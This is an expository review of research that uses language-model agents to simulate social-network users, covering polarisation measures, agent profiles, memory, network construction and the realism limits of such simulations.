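# Simulating social-network users with language-model agents to test remedies for polarisation: methods and limits of realism

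## What is being simulated, and how polarisation is measured

A social-media simulation with language-model agents is an artificial social network whose users are computer programs. Each program, or agent, represents one person, and a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to continue whatever text it receives, generates its actions. Researchers give the model a profile (age, politics, some traits, perhaps past posts), show it a few messages from other agents and ask what this person would do next. They repeat this for dozens or hundreds of agents over many rounds, then change one thing about the platform, such as the order of posts, and run the simulation again.

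Much of this work concerns political polarisation. Simulations let researchers test the many proposed remedies for divided platforms, such as feeds in chronological order, rankings that lift posts likely to be valued on both sides of a divide, and hidden follower counts, before anyone imposes them on the public. The results need careful interpretation because "polarisation" covers several different things, and a remedy that reduces one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

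### Why simulate at all

Records of real users, the obvious alternative to simulation, have become harder to get. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free interface for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later, according to Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026). Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now lets vetted researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms, but getting access in practice has proved difficult. In Britain, an expert taskforce spent a year on the problem and concluded that researchers still face significant barriers, according to Gardener's *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (2026).

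Even a perfect record of what people did under one feed would not show what they would have done under another. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) make this point about observational data in general. Causes are also hard to separate. If two connected users agree about everything, the platform may have introduced them because they were alike, they may have found each other unaided, or one may have persuaded the other. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues note in *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (2026) that researchers can hardly vary users' choices, platform design and network structure one at a time on a real network.

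Live experiments vary one thing at a time, but they are expensive. They also face ethical, legal and practical limits because a bad design may harm the people who use it, as Barolo explains in *From Tokens to Agents* (2026). Two studies of people who deactivated their accounts, one in the United States and one in Bosnia and Herzegovina, reached conflicting results on polarisation, according to *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023). Deactivation studies also provide little evidence about how a better platform would affect its users, because they only test the effect of leaving an existing one.

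A researcher can run a simulation twice with the same population and starting point, changing only one rule between runs. But no people take part, so the reliability of the results depends on how closely the agents resemble people. Most of the difficulties discussed later arise from this dependence.

### From Schelling to language models

Agent-based models, in which many individuals follow local rules and the researcher observes the overall pattern, are older than language models. Social scientists have used them since the early 1970s, when the economist Thomas Schelling modelled segregation. In the best-known version, two kinds of household occupy a grid, and a household moves when too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Quite mild preferences produce sharply divided neighbourhoods that no household intended.

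Critics also objected that Schelling's model omits real causes of segregation, such as discriminatory lending and structural racism, and the field has faced similar objections ever since. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) make the general point that an agent-based model can supply a sufficient explanation of a pattern but cannot show that the explanation is necessary, since other mechanisms may produce the same pattern.

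Agent-based modelling grew rapidly in the 1990s and early 2000s because computers had become cheap, and it gained a dedicated journal and a scholarly association. After 2010 the field stalled. Data from real platforms had become abundant, and critics asked why modellers still relied on intuition to invent their agents' rules. Attempts to replicate published models mostly failed, and some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs. The agents were also very simple. In models of opinion, for instance, an agent's stance was a number that a formula moved towards or away from a neighbour's number.

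LLMs revived the method in 2023. Park and colleagues placed LLM agents with memories and plans in a small game-like town and observed recognisably social behaviour. In the same year, Törnberg and colleagues put LLM agents on a simulated social platform to compare feed algorithms. These agents read and write sentences, so a polite post and a sneering post that express the same opinion can have different effects. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues observe that the two posts may be identical in a purely numerical model. Larooij and Törnberg argue in their review that LLMs may well aggravate the older complaint rather than answer it, since nobody can readily inspect why a model produced a given reply, and the same input can yield different replies.

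### One round of a simulation

Designs differ a great deal in detail, but nearly all of them are variations on one cycle.

1. The researcher writes each agent's profile. The template in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) has slots for a name, a username, an age, a gender and an education, and tells the model to act consistently with them. Many studies add a starting stance, meaning a position on one topic, usually on a numbered scale.

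2. The simulator picks who is active and builds a feed, the list of posts that an agent sees at that step. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, lets each of a hundred agents wake with probability 0.4 in every round and shows it at most ten posts. Other designs have no ranked list at all: one agent writes a post and all its neighbours receive it.

3. The agent acts. The LLM reads profile and feed together and chooses from a menu, which may contain posting, replying, liking, reposting, following, unfollowing or doing nothing. The simulator carries out the choice. If the menu includes following, this step redraws the network as well.

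4. The agent revises its stance, or keeps it. This is the belief update. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues give the model the recipient's current stance in words, a description of how stubborn this person is, the incoming post, and a note on whether the sender is a direct connection. The model returns one of eleven verbal stances, which the simulator converts back into a number between −1 and +1.

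5. The researcher measures. Stances, ties and actions go into a handful of statistics, and the next round begins.

A run is one complete pass of the simulation from a random starting point. Because LLM replies vary, a single run is weak evidence, and researchers usually average over several. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues use ten per condition, and Bin Tareaf uses eight in the main experiments.

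The fourth step is optional, so readers should first check whether a study includes it. One prompt in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives each agent a stance on AI regulation from −2 to +2, a feed of its neighbours' recent posts and a choice of four actions. It also includes an instruction to keep the stance fixed for the whole run. This design works well for studying who reposts what, but it cannot produce evidence about persuasion because the agents cannot change their stances.

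A stance inferred from public posts mixes up what agents believe with how willing they are to post, so Bin Tareaf asks every agent for its stance privately, off the platform, every five rounds. But the question is itself a prompt and can influence the answer. The original question included the agent's previous answer and the average opinion in the posts it had seen. When Bin Tareaf removed these reminders and repeated ten conditions, agents' answers moved further from neutral, because the reminders had been pulling stances towards the average of the feed. The main findings held, and 29 of 36 effects kept their direction, but the original questionnaire had partly determined the measured level of extremity.

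### Three things called polarisation

According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), nearly all definitions of polarisation describe some sharpening of differences. The definitions otherwise vary. *SimPol* (2026), a simulation of political beliefs in European countries, lists nine senses of the word, taken from Bramson and colleagues, that apply to opinions on a single scale. A population polarised in one sense need not be polarised in the others. For example, it may form two tight, well-separated groups while the distance between its most extreme members stays small.

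For work on social media, three broad kinds of polarisation matter more than the nine finer ones. Ideological or issue polarisation, as political scientists often call it, is how far apart people's positions are, or how cleanly they fall into camps. Affective polarisation is the dislike and distrust between groups, whatever the distance between their opinions. Lerman, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Affective Polarization and Dynamics of Information Spread in Online Networks*, measured it by scoring the emotion and toxicity of replies. They found that replies between users of the same ideology tended to be positive, while replies across the divide were negative and toxic. Interactional or structural polarisation is how rarely members of different camps follow or answer one another.

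Studies of people give little reason to expect these measures to rise and fall together. *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (2026) tabulates earlier studies, including a review of American survey data by Lelkes, who found that hostility between party camps had grown but ideological distance had not necessarily done so. It also lists a comparison of Israeli political discussion on three platforms, in which like-minded contact was high on Twitter and lowest on Facebook, while WhatsApp showed some depolarisation.

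Even polarisation of stance covers several distinct properties. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, placed 1.14 million survey respondents on common scales and ranked countries by how widely opinions spread, by whether they form two peaks, and by whether a person's social views predict their economic views. The rankings barely agree. Spread and two-peakedness correlate at −0.15 across 131 countries. Two-peakedness and the alignment of social and economic views correlate at −0.08 across 83, and spread and alignment at +0.28. These figures compare countries and do not follow any of them over time, so they don't directly show what a change to a feed would do. Still, the weak correlations make it hard to defend a study that reports one statistic and calls it polarisation.

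Simulated societies can also improve on one measure but not on another. When Bin Tareaf varied the mix of personalities among agents, the societies with the most similar members ended with much less spread in their opinions than the baseline, but with more segregated ties. Their members had come to agree with one another and had stopped arguing across the remaining divide. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, a chronological feed spread attention more evenly among users but did not reduce their tendency to follow their own side.

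An echo chamber is a part of a network where people mostly meet views like their own. Larooij and Törnberg write that the ubiquity of echo chambers "remains contested", and there are many studies on each side. *Affective Polarization in Online Climate Change Discourse on Twitter* (2020) describes them as significant but only part of the picture, because people with opposed views do interact, and this contact does not necessarily reduce polarisation. Many researchers also hold that division on social media simply mirrors division in society. A simulation that produces dense echo chambers is therefore not necessarily realistic, and may exaggerate how common they are.

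### The measures

Take N agents, and let xᵢ be the stance of agent i on a scale where 0 is neutral. Let x̄ be the average stance. A widely used measure of polarised stances is their variance:

Variance = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Variance is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum when half the population sits at each end of the scale. That maximum depends on the scale, so raw variances from different scales can't be compared directly. The baseline variance is 0.64 for Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, whose scale runs from −1 to +1 and has a maximum variance of 1. It is 1.26 for Bin Tareaf, whose scale runs from −3 to +3 and has a maximum of 9. As shares of the maximum, the two figures are 0.64 and 0.14, so the second society is less divided even though its raw variance is about twice as large.

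Variance also cannot distinguish two camps from a broad scatter. A group with five people at −1 and five at +1 has a variance of 1, but so does a group with six people at 0 and one each at −2, −1, +1 and +2. Some researchers therefore add a test for two peaks in the distribution.

The mean distance from neutral measures how extreme people are, without regard to side:

Mean distance = (1/N) Σ |xᵢ|

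Some papers call this extremity or extremization.

For ties, the usual choice is the E-I index. Divide the agents into groups, count the external ties E that cross between groups and the internal ties I that stay inside one, and compute:

E-I = (E − I) / (E + I)

The result runs from −1, when every tie stays within a group, to +1, when every tie crosses between groups. Bin Tareaf reverses the sign and calls the result echo-chamber closure, so higher values mean more segregation. Papers also differ in how they define the groups, which are either fixed, such as political parties, or based on which side of neutral an agent currently stands.

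Stance assortativity does without groups. It is the correlation between the stances at the two ends of a tie:

r = Σ (xᵢ − m)(xⱼ − m) / Σ (xᵢ − m)²

Both sums run over all ties, counting each tie once in each direction, and m is the average stance over all those tie-ends. In a network of one-way follows, the formula treats followers and the people they follow separately. A value near +1 means that people are tied to others who think as they do, and a value near 0 means that tied pairs are no more alike than expected by chance.

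The Gini coefficient measures something else again, the inequality of attention. If yᵢ is the number of followers or reposts that agent i has, and ȳ is the average:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ| / (2N² ȳ)

The coefficient is 0 when all users have the same number of followers. It is 0.9 when one user out of ten has all the followers, and it approaches 1 as more users without followers are added.

### A worked example

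Ten invented users, A to J, argue about one proposal, and each holds an opinion on a scale from −3 to +3. In the first camp, A is at −3, B, C and D are at −2, and E is at −1. In the second, F is at +3, G, H and I are at +2, and J is at +1. Six ties connect users within the first camp (A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–A, A–C), six matching ties connect users within the second (F–G, G–H, H–I, I–J, J–F, F–H), and three connect the two camps (A–F, C–H, E–J).

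The mean stance is 0 and the squared stances add up to 44, so the variance is 4.4. The distances from neutral add up to 20, so the mean distance is 2.0. With three ties between groups and twelve within them, the E-I index is (3 − 12)/15 = −0.6. Assortativity is about +0.51.

Suppose the platform introduces people to their opponents, and six ties within the camps are replaced by ties between the camps, but nobody changes their mind. Alternatively, suppose the ties stay the same but the second camp wins the argument completely, so A to E all move to +2 and F to J all move to +3.

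| | Start | New ties, same stances | Same ties, everyone converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of stances | 4.40 | 4.40 | 0.25 |
| Mean distance from neutral | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| E-I index, groups by current side | −0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| E-I index, groups by original camp | −0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 |

A paper could truthfully report any one of these four rows, and its conclusion could depend on which it chose. The new ties would look like a success in a study that reported only the E-I index, and a failure in one that reported only stances. In the last column, variance has almost vanished, so by that measure polarisation has almost disappeared. Yet the average user is more extreme than before, and every tie now joins people on the same side, which is the most complete echo chamber the E-I index can register. If the groups are instead defined as the original camps, the index has not changed.

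The −1.00 is somewhat suspect, since no user in that column made or broke a tie. When nearly everyone is on one side, nearly every tie will fall within that side. If ten users are split nine to one and everyone is connected to everyone else, 36 ties fall within the majority and 9 cross between the camps. That gives −0.6, the same figure as in the starting network, although nobody has avoided anybody. Bin Tareaf warns of this and always interprets closure alongside variance. The problem may also affect those results. Closure differed between the personality mixes by nearly half a point in places, while assortativity, which allows for the overall mix of stances, stayed close to zero throughout. In a large society split 80 to 20, random ties would produce a closure of 0.36, which is also the baseline average in that study. Bin Tareaf did find that the personality mix shifted closure by more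 than variance alone could explain, but variance does not directly measure the balance between camps, so some of the apparent segregation could still come from their unequal sizes.

None of these formulas measures hostility. If the ten users replaced every courteous reply with an insult, the values in the table would stay the same. To find out whether a redesign makes opponents dislike each other less, a researcher has to score the text of the replies, as Lerman and colleagues did with replies from real people, or ask the agents how they feel about the other side.

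## Writing the agents' profiles and starting opinions

Agents can be hostile to the other side before they read any posts. If a researcher asks a new agent to rate the opposing party, the rating can only come from the agent's profile and from what the LLM associates with people who fit that profile. Some of the polarisation at the end of a run may therefore have been there at the start. The amount depends on where the profiles came from and how the researcher worded them.

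### Sources of profiles

Invented characters are the easiest profiles to write. In *Decoding Echo Chambers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave each of 50 agents a random gender and a random age from 18 to 64. They also gave each agent one of two levels, with equal probability, of each of the Big Five, the dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. They numbered the agents instead of naming them because names carry associations. Such a population is good enough for testing whether opinions separate more on one shape of network than on another. It can't support claims about a real country's voters, because random assignment removes the relationships between age, personality and opinion found in real people.

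A slightly more realistic method is to sample a few traits from real population figures. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* did this with age, gender and education for 15,000 agents, and an LLM supplied matching names. This is easy at any scale and lets researchers check, for example, whether an effect holds across age groups. But the profiles did not include political views, so they could not support conclusions about partisan division. The traits also had little influence. The widest gap between education levels in engagement with news was less than a tenth of the smallest effect of changing the feed (0.188 against 2.136 on a log scale). The researchers dropped the 1,165 agents that never acted, so their results leave out silent users.

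Surveys preserve the combinations of traits and opinions that occur in real people. The usual source is the American National Election Studies (ANES), a public survey of voters that runs every four years. Larooij and Törnberg turned each sampled respondent into one agent, then had an LLM add an occupation and hobbies. Researchers who need other questions can pay to recruit their own respondents. *MOSAIC* (2025) turned answers from participants on the online panel Prolific into written profiles, with details such as significant life events and what they value in friends. Survey-based profiles can give a simulation a realistic mix of political views, but the questionnaires don't record how people post.

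A researcher can build an agent's profile from a real user's post history, either by pasting old posts into the prompt or by having an LLM condense them first. *PolicySim* (2026) does the latter, producing a short summary of the user's likely identity, interests, posting style and habits of interaction. Both methods need access to user data, which platforms have restricted, and both raise a problem of consent. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, acknowledge that the X users in their data never explicitly agreed to have a model imitate them, and that the same technique could help an impersonator.

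Long interviews are the most expensive source of profiles. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and gave an LLM the transcripts. They then checked how often each agent's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, matched the real person's. In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, agents with only demographic profiles matched 60.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% for giving everyone the most common answer. Agents given a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves did no better, at 59.7%. Interviews raised the figure to 69.4%, answers to other survey questions to 69.3%, and the two together to 72.8%. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later,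 they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

An ordinary questionnaire thus did as well as a two-hour interview. A shorter interview might also be enough, since deleting a random 80% of each transcript only lowered accuracy to 67.1%. But these figures measure accuracy on survey answers, not whether an agent built from an interview would repost or follow accounts as the real person does.

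### Thin and rich profiles

Profiles from any of these sources can be short or long. *More Is Not More* (2026) uses five levels of detail, from no profile to a list of demographic facts followed by a biography of about 150 words. Here are two profiles of the same invented person.

> **Thin:** You are a 41-year-old woman with a college degree.
>
> **Rich:** You are a 41-year-old married woman from Ohio with a college degree and a middle income. You go to church most weeks. You consider yourself slightly conservative. You are a moderate Republican. You voted for Donald Trump in 2020. You love the police. You hate the Democratic Party. You think the country's biggest problems are inflation and schools. You work as a dental hygienist and like gardening and true-crime podcasts.

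In an ANES-based study, nearly all of the rich profile would come from the respondent's answers, but an LLM would have made up the job and hobbies. The sentences with "love" and "hate" come from a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate groups and public figures from 0 to 100. Under a common rule, a rating of 10 or less is written as "hate" and 90 or more as "love". Ratings in between produce no sentence, so a respondent who rates the Democrats at 11 rather than 10 gets no sentence about them.

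Some researchers let the LLM invent far more. The prompt in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) asks for a character of 120 to 150 words, including a most memorable experience and a life goal, using only sex, age, education and income. The invented details add no information about any real person and may even do harm. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that as the LLM added detail, profiles became more positive and subjective, and the simulated answers became more skewed.

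### Setting the starting stances

The simplest method is to assign stances at random. Wang and colleagues spread theirs evenly between −2 and +2. If the scale has five whole-number positions, the agents start with an opinion variance of 2, half the possible maximum. Random stances make different networks easy to compare, since each can start from the same opinions. However, the researcher has to assume how much the agents disagree at the start, and an agent's stance may conflict with its profile.

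Another option is to give the LLM a profile and ask what this person would think. This can produce far too little disagreement. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) chose three survey questions to be as divisive as possible and put them to agents with randomly chosen personalities, all running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agents were unanimous from the start on two questions, and their consensus score on the third was 0.907 out of 1. *MetaPersona* (2026) tries to base such guesses on research. It selects hidden attributes relevant to the task from a database of published social science, and sets their values according to how that research links them to demographics.

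Researchers can measure an agent's starting opinion from a real person's survey answer or past behaviour. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) scored at least 50 of each user's tweets as pro-Republican (+1), pro-Democratic (−1) or neutral (0), and averaged the scores. It classed users as partisan if their average was above 0.25 or below −0.25. Measurement is the only one of these methods that ties the starting level of polarisation to real people, but it only works for topics they have already posted or answered questions about.

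### Memory

An LLM retains nothing between calls, so an agent's memory is text that the simulator stores and adds to the next prompt. *PolicySim*'s prompt template contains the profile, then the incoming message, then the latest memory entry. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* keeps only an agent's feeds and actions from the last five steps.

Wang and colleagues give each agent a short-term memory, which summarises the day's conversations, and a long-term memory, which compresses everything earlier. At the end of each day, the LLM reads both and revises the agent's stance. One agent began with a fairly balanced view of euthanasia but strongly opposed it by the eighth day, citing a remembered contact who had stressed the value of life. Summarising keeps prompts short, but any argument the LLM leaves out can no longer influence the agent.

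Material in the prompt also tends to dominate the conversation. When Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues let agents see their own earlier survey answers, the agents fixed on the survey topic until every message was about it. The effect on opinions depended on the model. Among agents running on a version of Qwen, consensus fell by 0.107 from one survey to the next when they couldn't see their earlier answers, and barely changed when they could. Agents running on another model, Minitaur, behaved the same either way.

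### How a few sentences can divide a network

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, directly tested how much the wording of profiles contributes to polarisation. They used Larooij and Törnberg's platform and gave each agent a rich profile from the 2020 ANES, much like the example above, and a public biography of at most 140 characters written by an LLM. An agent's profile goes into every prompt for that agent and is hidden from the other agents, which see its biography when they decide whether to follow it.

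The researchers then removed political sentences in three cumulative steps: the loves and hates, then the party, then the vote. Ideology, important problems, demographics and hobbies stayed in, so the agents still had political views. In one set of simulations the researchers removed the sentences only from the public biographies, and in another they removed them from the profiles as well.

Each setting had ten runs of 5,000 steps with 500 agents, using GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-5.4-mini cost more, so its runs had 200 agents and 2,000 steps. Before each simulation, the agents answered a questionnaire that asked for thermometer ratings of both parties, whether members of each party were, for example, honest or selfish, and whom the agent would follow. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with a feed that promotes posts from the opposing party. The other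 models and a chronological feed gave consistent results.

| Removed from the profile | Gap in warmth towards the two parties | Gaps in traits and willingness to follow | Cross-party ties in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points wider than in the survey | Near the maximum | Almost none |
| Loves and hates | Matches the survey | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Also party | Narrower than in the survey | Smaller | Many more; Republican agents near the real rate |
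| Also vote | Narrower than in the survey | Smaller still | Democratic agents near the real rate too |

With full profiles, every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent described Democrats in similar terms. Removing the same sentences from only the public biographies made little difference to the network, so the segregation came mainly from each agent's own prompt. With the shorter profiles, strongly partisan agents also lost some of their advantage in reposts, but clustering in the network did not change significantly. The platform does not update agents' beliefs, so these results are not evidence about persuasion.

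The "real rate" in the table is 21.5%, the share of cross-party connections in a study of American state legislators on Twitter. Michailidis and colleagues describe the network as moving toward "almost full integration". That seems too strong, because a network with 21.5% of its ties across parties has an E-I index of −0.57 and is still heavily divided.

No version of the profile matched all the evidence. Without the loves and hates, the agents' feelings were about right, but their network was still too segregated. When the profile was cut further until the network looked right, their feelings were too mild. In the shortest version, 46.0% of Democratic and 22.4% of Republican agents said they would follow an opponent. On Twitter in 2012, the comparable figures were 33% of liberals and 20% of conservatives, though that sample covered people who followed politicians and were probably more partisan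 than most. Michailidis and colleagues therefore warn against choosing a profile because it fits a benchmark. They recommend publishing the exact prompt, along with the rules that turned answers into sentences, and rerunning the simulation with each component removed.

Their proposed explanation is salience. A survey records where people stand on each question but not how much they care about it, whereas a profile turns every answer into an instruction that applies to every decision. To test whether other interests would reduce political polarisation, they told half the agents that they loved soccer and half that they hated it. Political polarisation did not change. Division over soccer grew as the profiles contained fewer political sentences, which fits the explanation, but it remained far smaller than political division. Prominence in the prompt is therefore probably not the only cause,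 and the LLM's learned associations with party labels may also matter.

The result also casts doubt on earlier work by Larooij and Törnberg. Their baseline network was segregated, with an average E-I index of −0.84, and they suggested that such problems may be built into the architecture of social media. But their profiles followed the same rule for loves and hates, which could instead explain much of the segregation.

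### What changes when agents get real histories

Building profiles from real posts might help, since posts show what a person chooses to talk about. Nudo and colleagues tested this with 1,186 X users who had discussed the 2024 American election. For each user they built one agent from a political leaning alone and another from the username, biography and 30 past tweets. Both then replied to a tweet that the real user had answered. The study used a large and a small model from each of the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families.

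The tweet histories made the agents more recognisable but also more extreme. DeepSeek agents simulating Republican users wrote pro-Republican replies about 45% of the time when given only the user's political leaning, and 95% of the time when given the tweets. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. Most models with histories also followed the party line more consistently than the users had. The larger Gemini model was the exception and came closest to the users' real political output.

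Hostility also rose when agents had histories. Perspective API, an automated classifier, rated about 5% of the real replies as toxic. Agents with only a leaning produced very few toxic replies, but Gemini agents with histories often exceeded the human level. For nearly all the models, the typical reply was more toxic than most of the 30 tweets in its prompt.

Nudo and colleagues call this generative exaggeration, meaning that the model picks out a person's most noticeable traits and amplifies them. It also shows in emojis and hashtags. About 87% of the human tweets had no emoji and 96% had no hashtag, while Mistral used them in over 49% of its replies. The rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common in DeepSeek's tweets as in people's. The models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. The researchers blame the way training rewards strongly partisan words, but their experiment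 does not test that explanation. The histories contained only tweets about the election, and the researchers accept that fuller histories might have changed the results.

Schwager and colleagues judged histories more favourably because they measured how close a generated reply came to the one the user actually wrote. They used embedding distance, which ranges from 0 for texts with the same meaning to a maximum of 2. For English-language users simulated with Llama 3.1 8B, the distance was 0.615 with no information about the user, 0.513 with a written biography and 0.428 with up to 29 past exchanges. Replies based on the biography alone were also nearly five times too long. The two studies are compatible, because an agent with a history can come closer to a user's words and subject while still being angrier and more partisan than the user.

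### Signs of caricature and flattening

Caricature exaggerates what sets a group apart, and flattening makes its members too much alike. One agent's replies may look plausible in either case, so a builder has to compare whole populations. Park and colleagues calculated several warning signs from their survey data.

| Measure | Demographic profiles | Interviews and surveys | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
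| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of all variation along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Agents with demographic profiles differ too little on any one question, which understates polarisation, but their ideology predicts their other views far too well, which overstates it. Another check is to ask an agent with no profile the same questions. Demographic agents agreed with this agent 75% of the time, but with the people they represented only 61% of the time.

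Even correct totals can hide a population of the wrong people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point, and measure how far each real respondent is from the nearest agent:

Coverage gap = D(people to nearest agent) / D(people to nearest other person)

D is the distance that 95% of the real respondents fall within. A value of 1 means that the agents cover the population as well as another sample of people would. On ANES questions, six LLMs scored between 1.28 and 1.37. Drawing every answer independently from the real totals, which ignores all connections between a person's views, scored 1.25. (This method had the advantage of using the real answers.)

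Measuring in the other direction, from each agent to the nearest person, helps identify the fault. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.84 on that ratio because its agents resembled typical people and left out the unusual ones. Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.21 because some of its agents had combinations of views unlike anyone's in the sample.

### Remedies

More information from real people makes agents more realistic, up to a point. Across the eight distortions that Park and colleagues measured, combined interviews and surveys closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic agents and participants. Adding or removing standard details is less dependable. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found no consistent effect from leaving out demographics and personality traits.

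Researchers have also tried fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on selected text. Schwager and colleagues trained Llama on the replies of 3,800 users and tested it on 650 others. Without any information about a user, the trained model reached a distance of 0.418, about the same as the untrained model with both a biography and a history (0.420). Giving the trained model both reduced the distance only to 0.397. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how people on the platform write rather than from knowing the individual. In Luxembourgish, training corrected the length of replies but moved their meaning further from what users had written. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) also reports mixed or adverse effects from fine-tuning, whereas providing examples of a user's style consistently made generated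 text harder to distinguish from human writing.

Park and colleagues got better results by training on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. Accuracy rose to 75.2%, and the training closed a median of 69.3% of the distortion gap. The same training with demographics alone reached only 62.2% and 28%. Someone testing a new platform will rarely have answers to the target questions, because nobody has used it yet.

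To train a whole simulated society, Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues sorted real social-media users into 25 types and trained a version of the model on each. After training, the Qwen agents no longer started out unanimous, and they changed their survey answers almost four times as often (a rate of 0.210 against 0.057). A classifier still identified 95% of their conversations correctly, down from nearly 100%. The researchers had no record of how real people's opinions would have changed in the same setting, so they could not tell whether the higher rate was realistic.

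## Building the network and feed, and letting agents post, share or reword messages

Two agents with opposite politics can argue only if one sees the other's posts. That depends on who follows whom and on the rule that selects posts for each feed, both of which the researcher sets. The simulation can therefore start with agents in echo chambers or with agents of different politics well mixed.

### Laying down the ties

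The simplest choice is a random network, also called an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which the simulator connects every pair of agents with the same probability. If 1,000 agents have five ties each on average, that probability is about 0.005. Two contacts of the same agent therefore have a 0.5% chance of being connected, so the network has almost no friendship groups. Ties also form regardless of politics. With two equal camps, about half the ties cross between them and the E-I index starts near 0, so any segregation at the end must have arisen during the run.

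A small-world network, or Watts–Strogatz graph, adds friendship groups. The simulator arranges the agents in a circle, ties each one to its nearest neighbours and then redirects a few ties at random. An agent's contacts often know each other, and the redirected ties keep the path between any two agents short. No agent has many more contacts than the others, so there are no influencers. Placing agents around the circle at random puts both camps in each cluster, while placing them in order of stance makes most clusters echo chambers from the start.

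In a scale-free network, a few influencers have far more ties than other agents. In the standard example, the Barabási–Albert model, agents join one at a time and tend to link to those that already have many ties, so early arrivals become hubs. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) built networks of 1,000 agents this way. Most agents had between three and five contacts, while the largest hub had 155. Attention is very unequal in such a network from the start, so a high Gini coefficient at the end of a run doesn't show that the feed caused the inequality. The outcome may also depend on which camp happens to get the biggest hubs, so a study needs many networks, not just many runs on one.

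Copying a real network avoids these assumptions. For *MIDSim*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected the follow relationships of people who had discussed a leak concerning reviewers at the machine-learning conference ICLR. A copied network keeps the real mix of like-minded and opposed contacts, including any effects of the platform's past recommendations. But it is usually incomplete. The data from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, contain 130 users and 209 relationships, fewer than two per person. The data from RedNote, another Chinese platform, exclude users who kept their relationships private.

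*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulator that can run a million agents, starts from a core of 196 real accounts with large followings and generates the rest. The generated users choose accounts that match their interests and follow the core accounts with probability 0.2, which builds hubs into the network.

Ties can also grow during the run, as they do on Larooij and Törnberg's platform, where agents decide whom to follow. *Y Social* (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated platform where new ties form in two ways. After an agent reads a post, the LLM may decide to follow or unfollow the author. A recommender also scores possible contacts and picks one at random, weighted by score, without calling the LLM. One scoring rule counts shared contacts, which favours clusters. Another multiplies the two agents' numbers of contacts, which favours hubs. The researcher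 can also tilt the recommendations towards agents with the same political leaning, so segregation in a network grown under that setting is largely a result of the researcher's choice.

The number of ties depends on how agents form them. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) compared a fixed rule with an LLM that judged from agents' text whether to form a tie. The typical agent consistently ended up with more ties when the LLM decided.

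### When an LLM chooses the friends

An LLM can also generate the whole starting network. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) gave six LLMs the same 50 invented Americans, described by gender, age, race, religion and party. In one version, the LLM generated all the friendships from a single prompt. In another, it played one person at a time and picked friends from a list of the other 49. A third version did the same but also showed the LLM the friendships formed so far.

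They compared the results with eight real friendship networks, including some among students, physicians and prisoners. The LLM produced much more realistic network structures when it played one person at a time than with the single prompt, although it had less information. Showing it the existing friendships helped further, because a few people then became far more popular than the rest. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap, this version's average distance from the real networks was 0.330. The best classical model, the small-world network, scored 0.499 even though its settings were fitted to the real data.

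The politics of these networks were much less realistic. The table compares results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose networks were closest in shape to real ones, with figures from an earlier study of Twitter.

| Measure | LLM sees profiles only | LLM also sees existing friendships | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-party ties, relative to chance | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Same-party ties, relative to chance | 1.85 | 1.69 | 1.40 |
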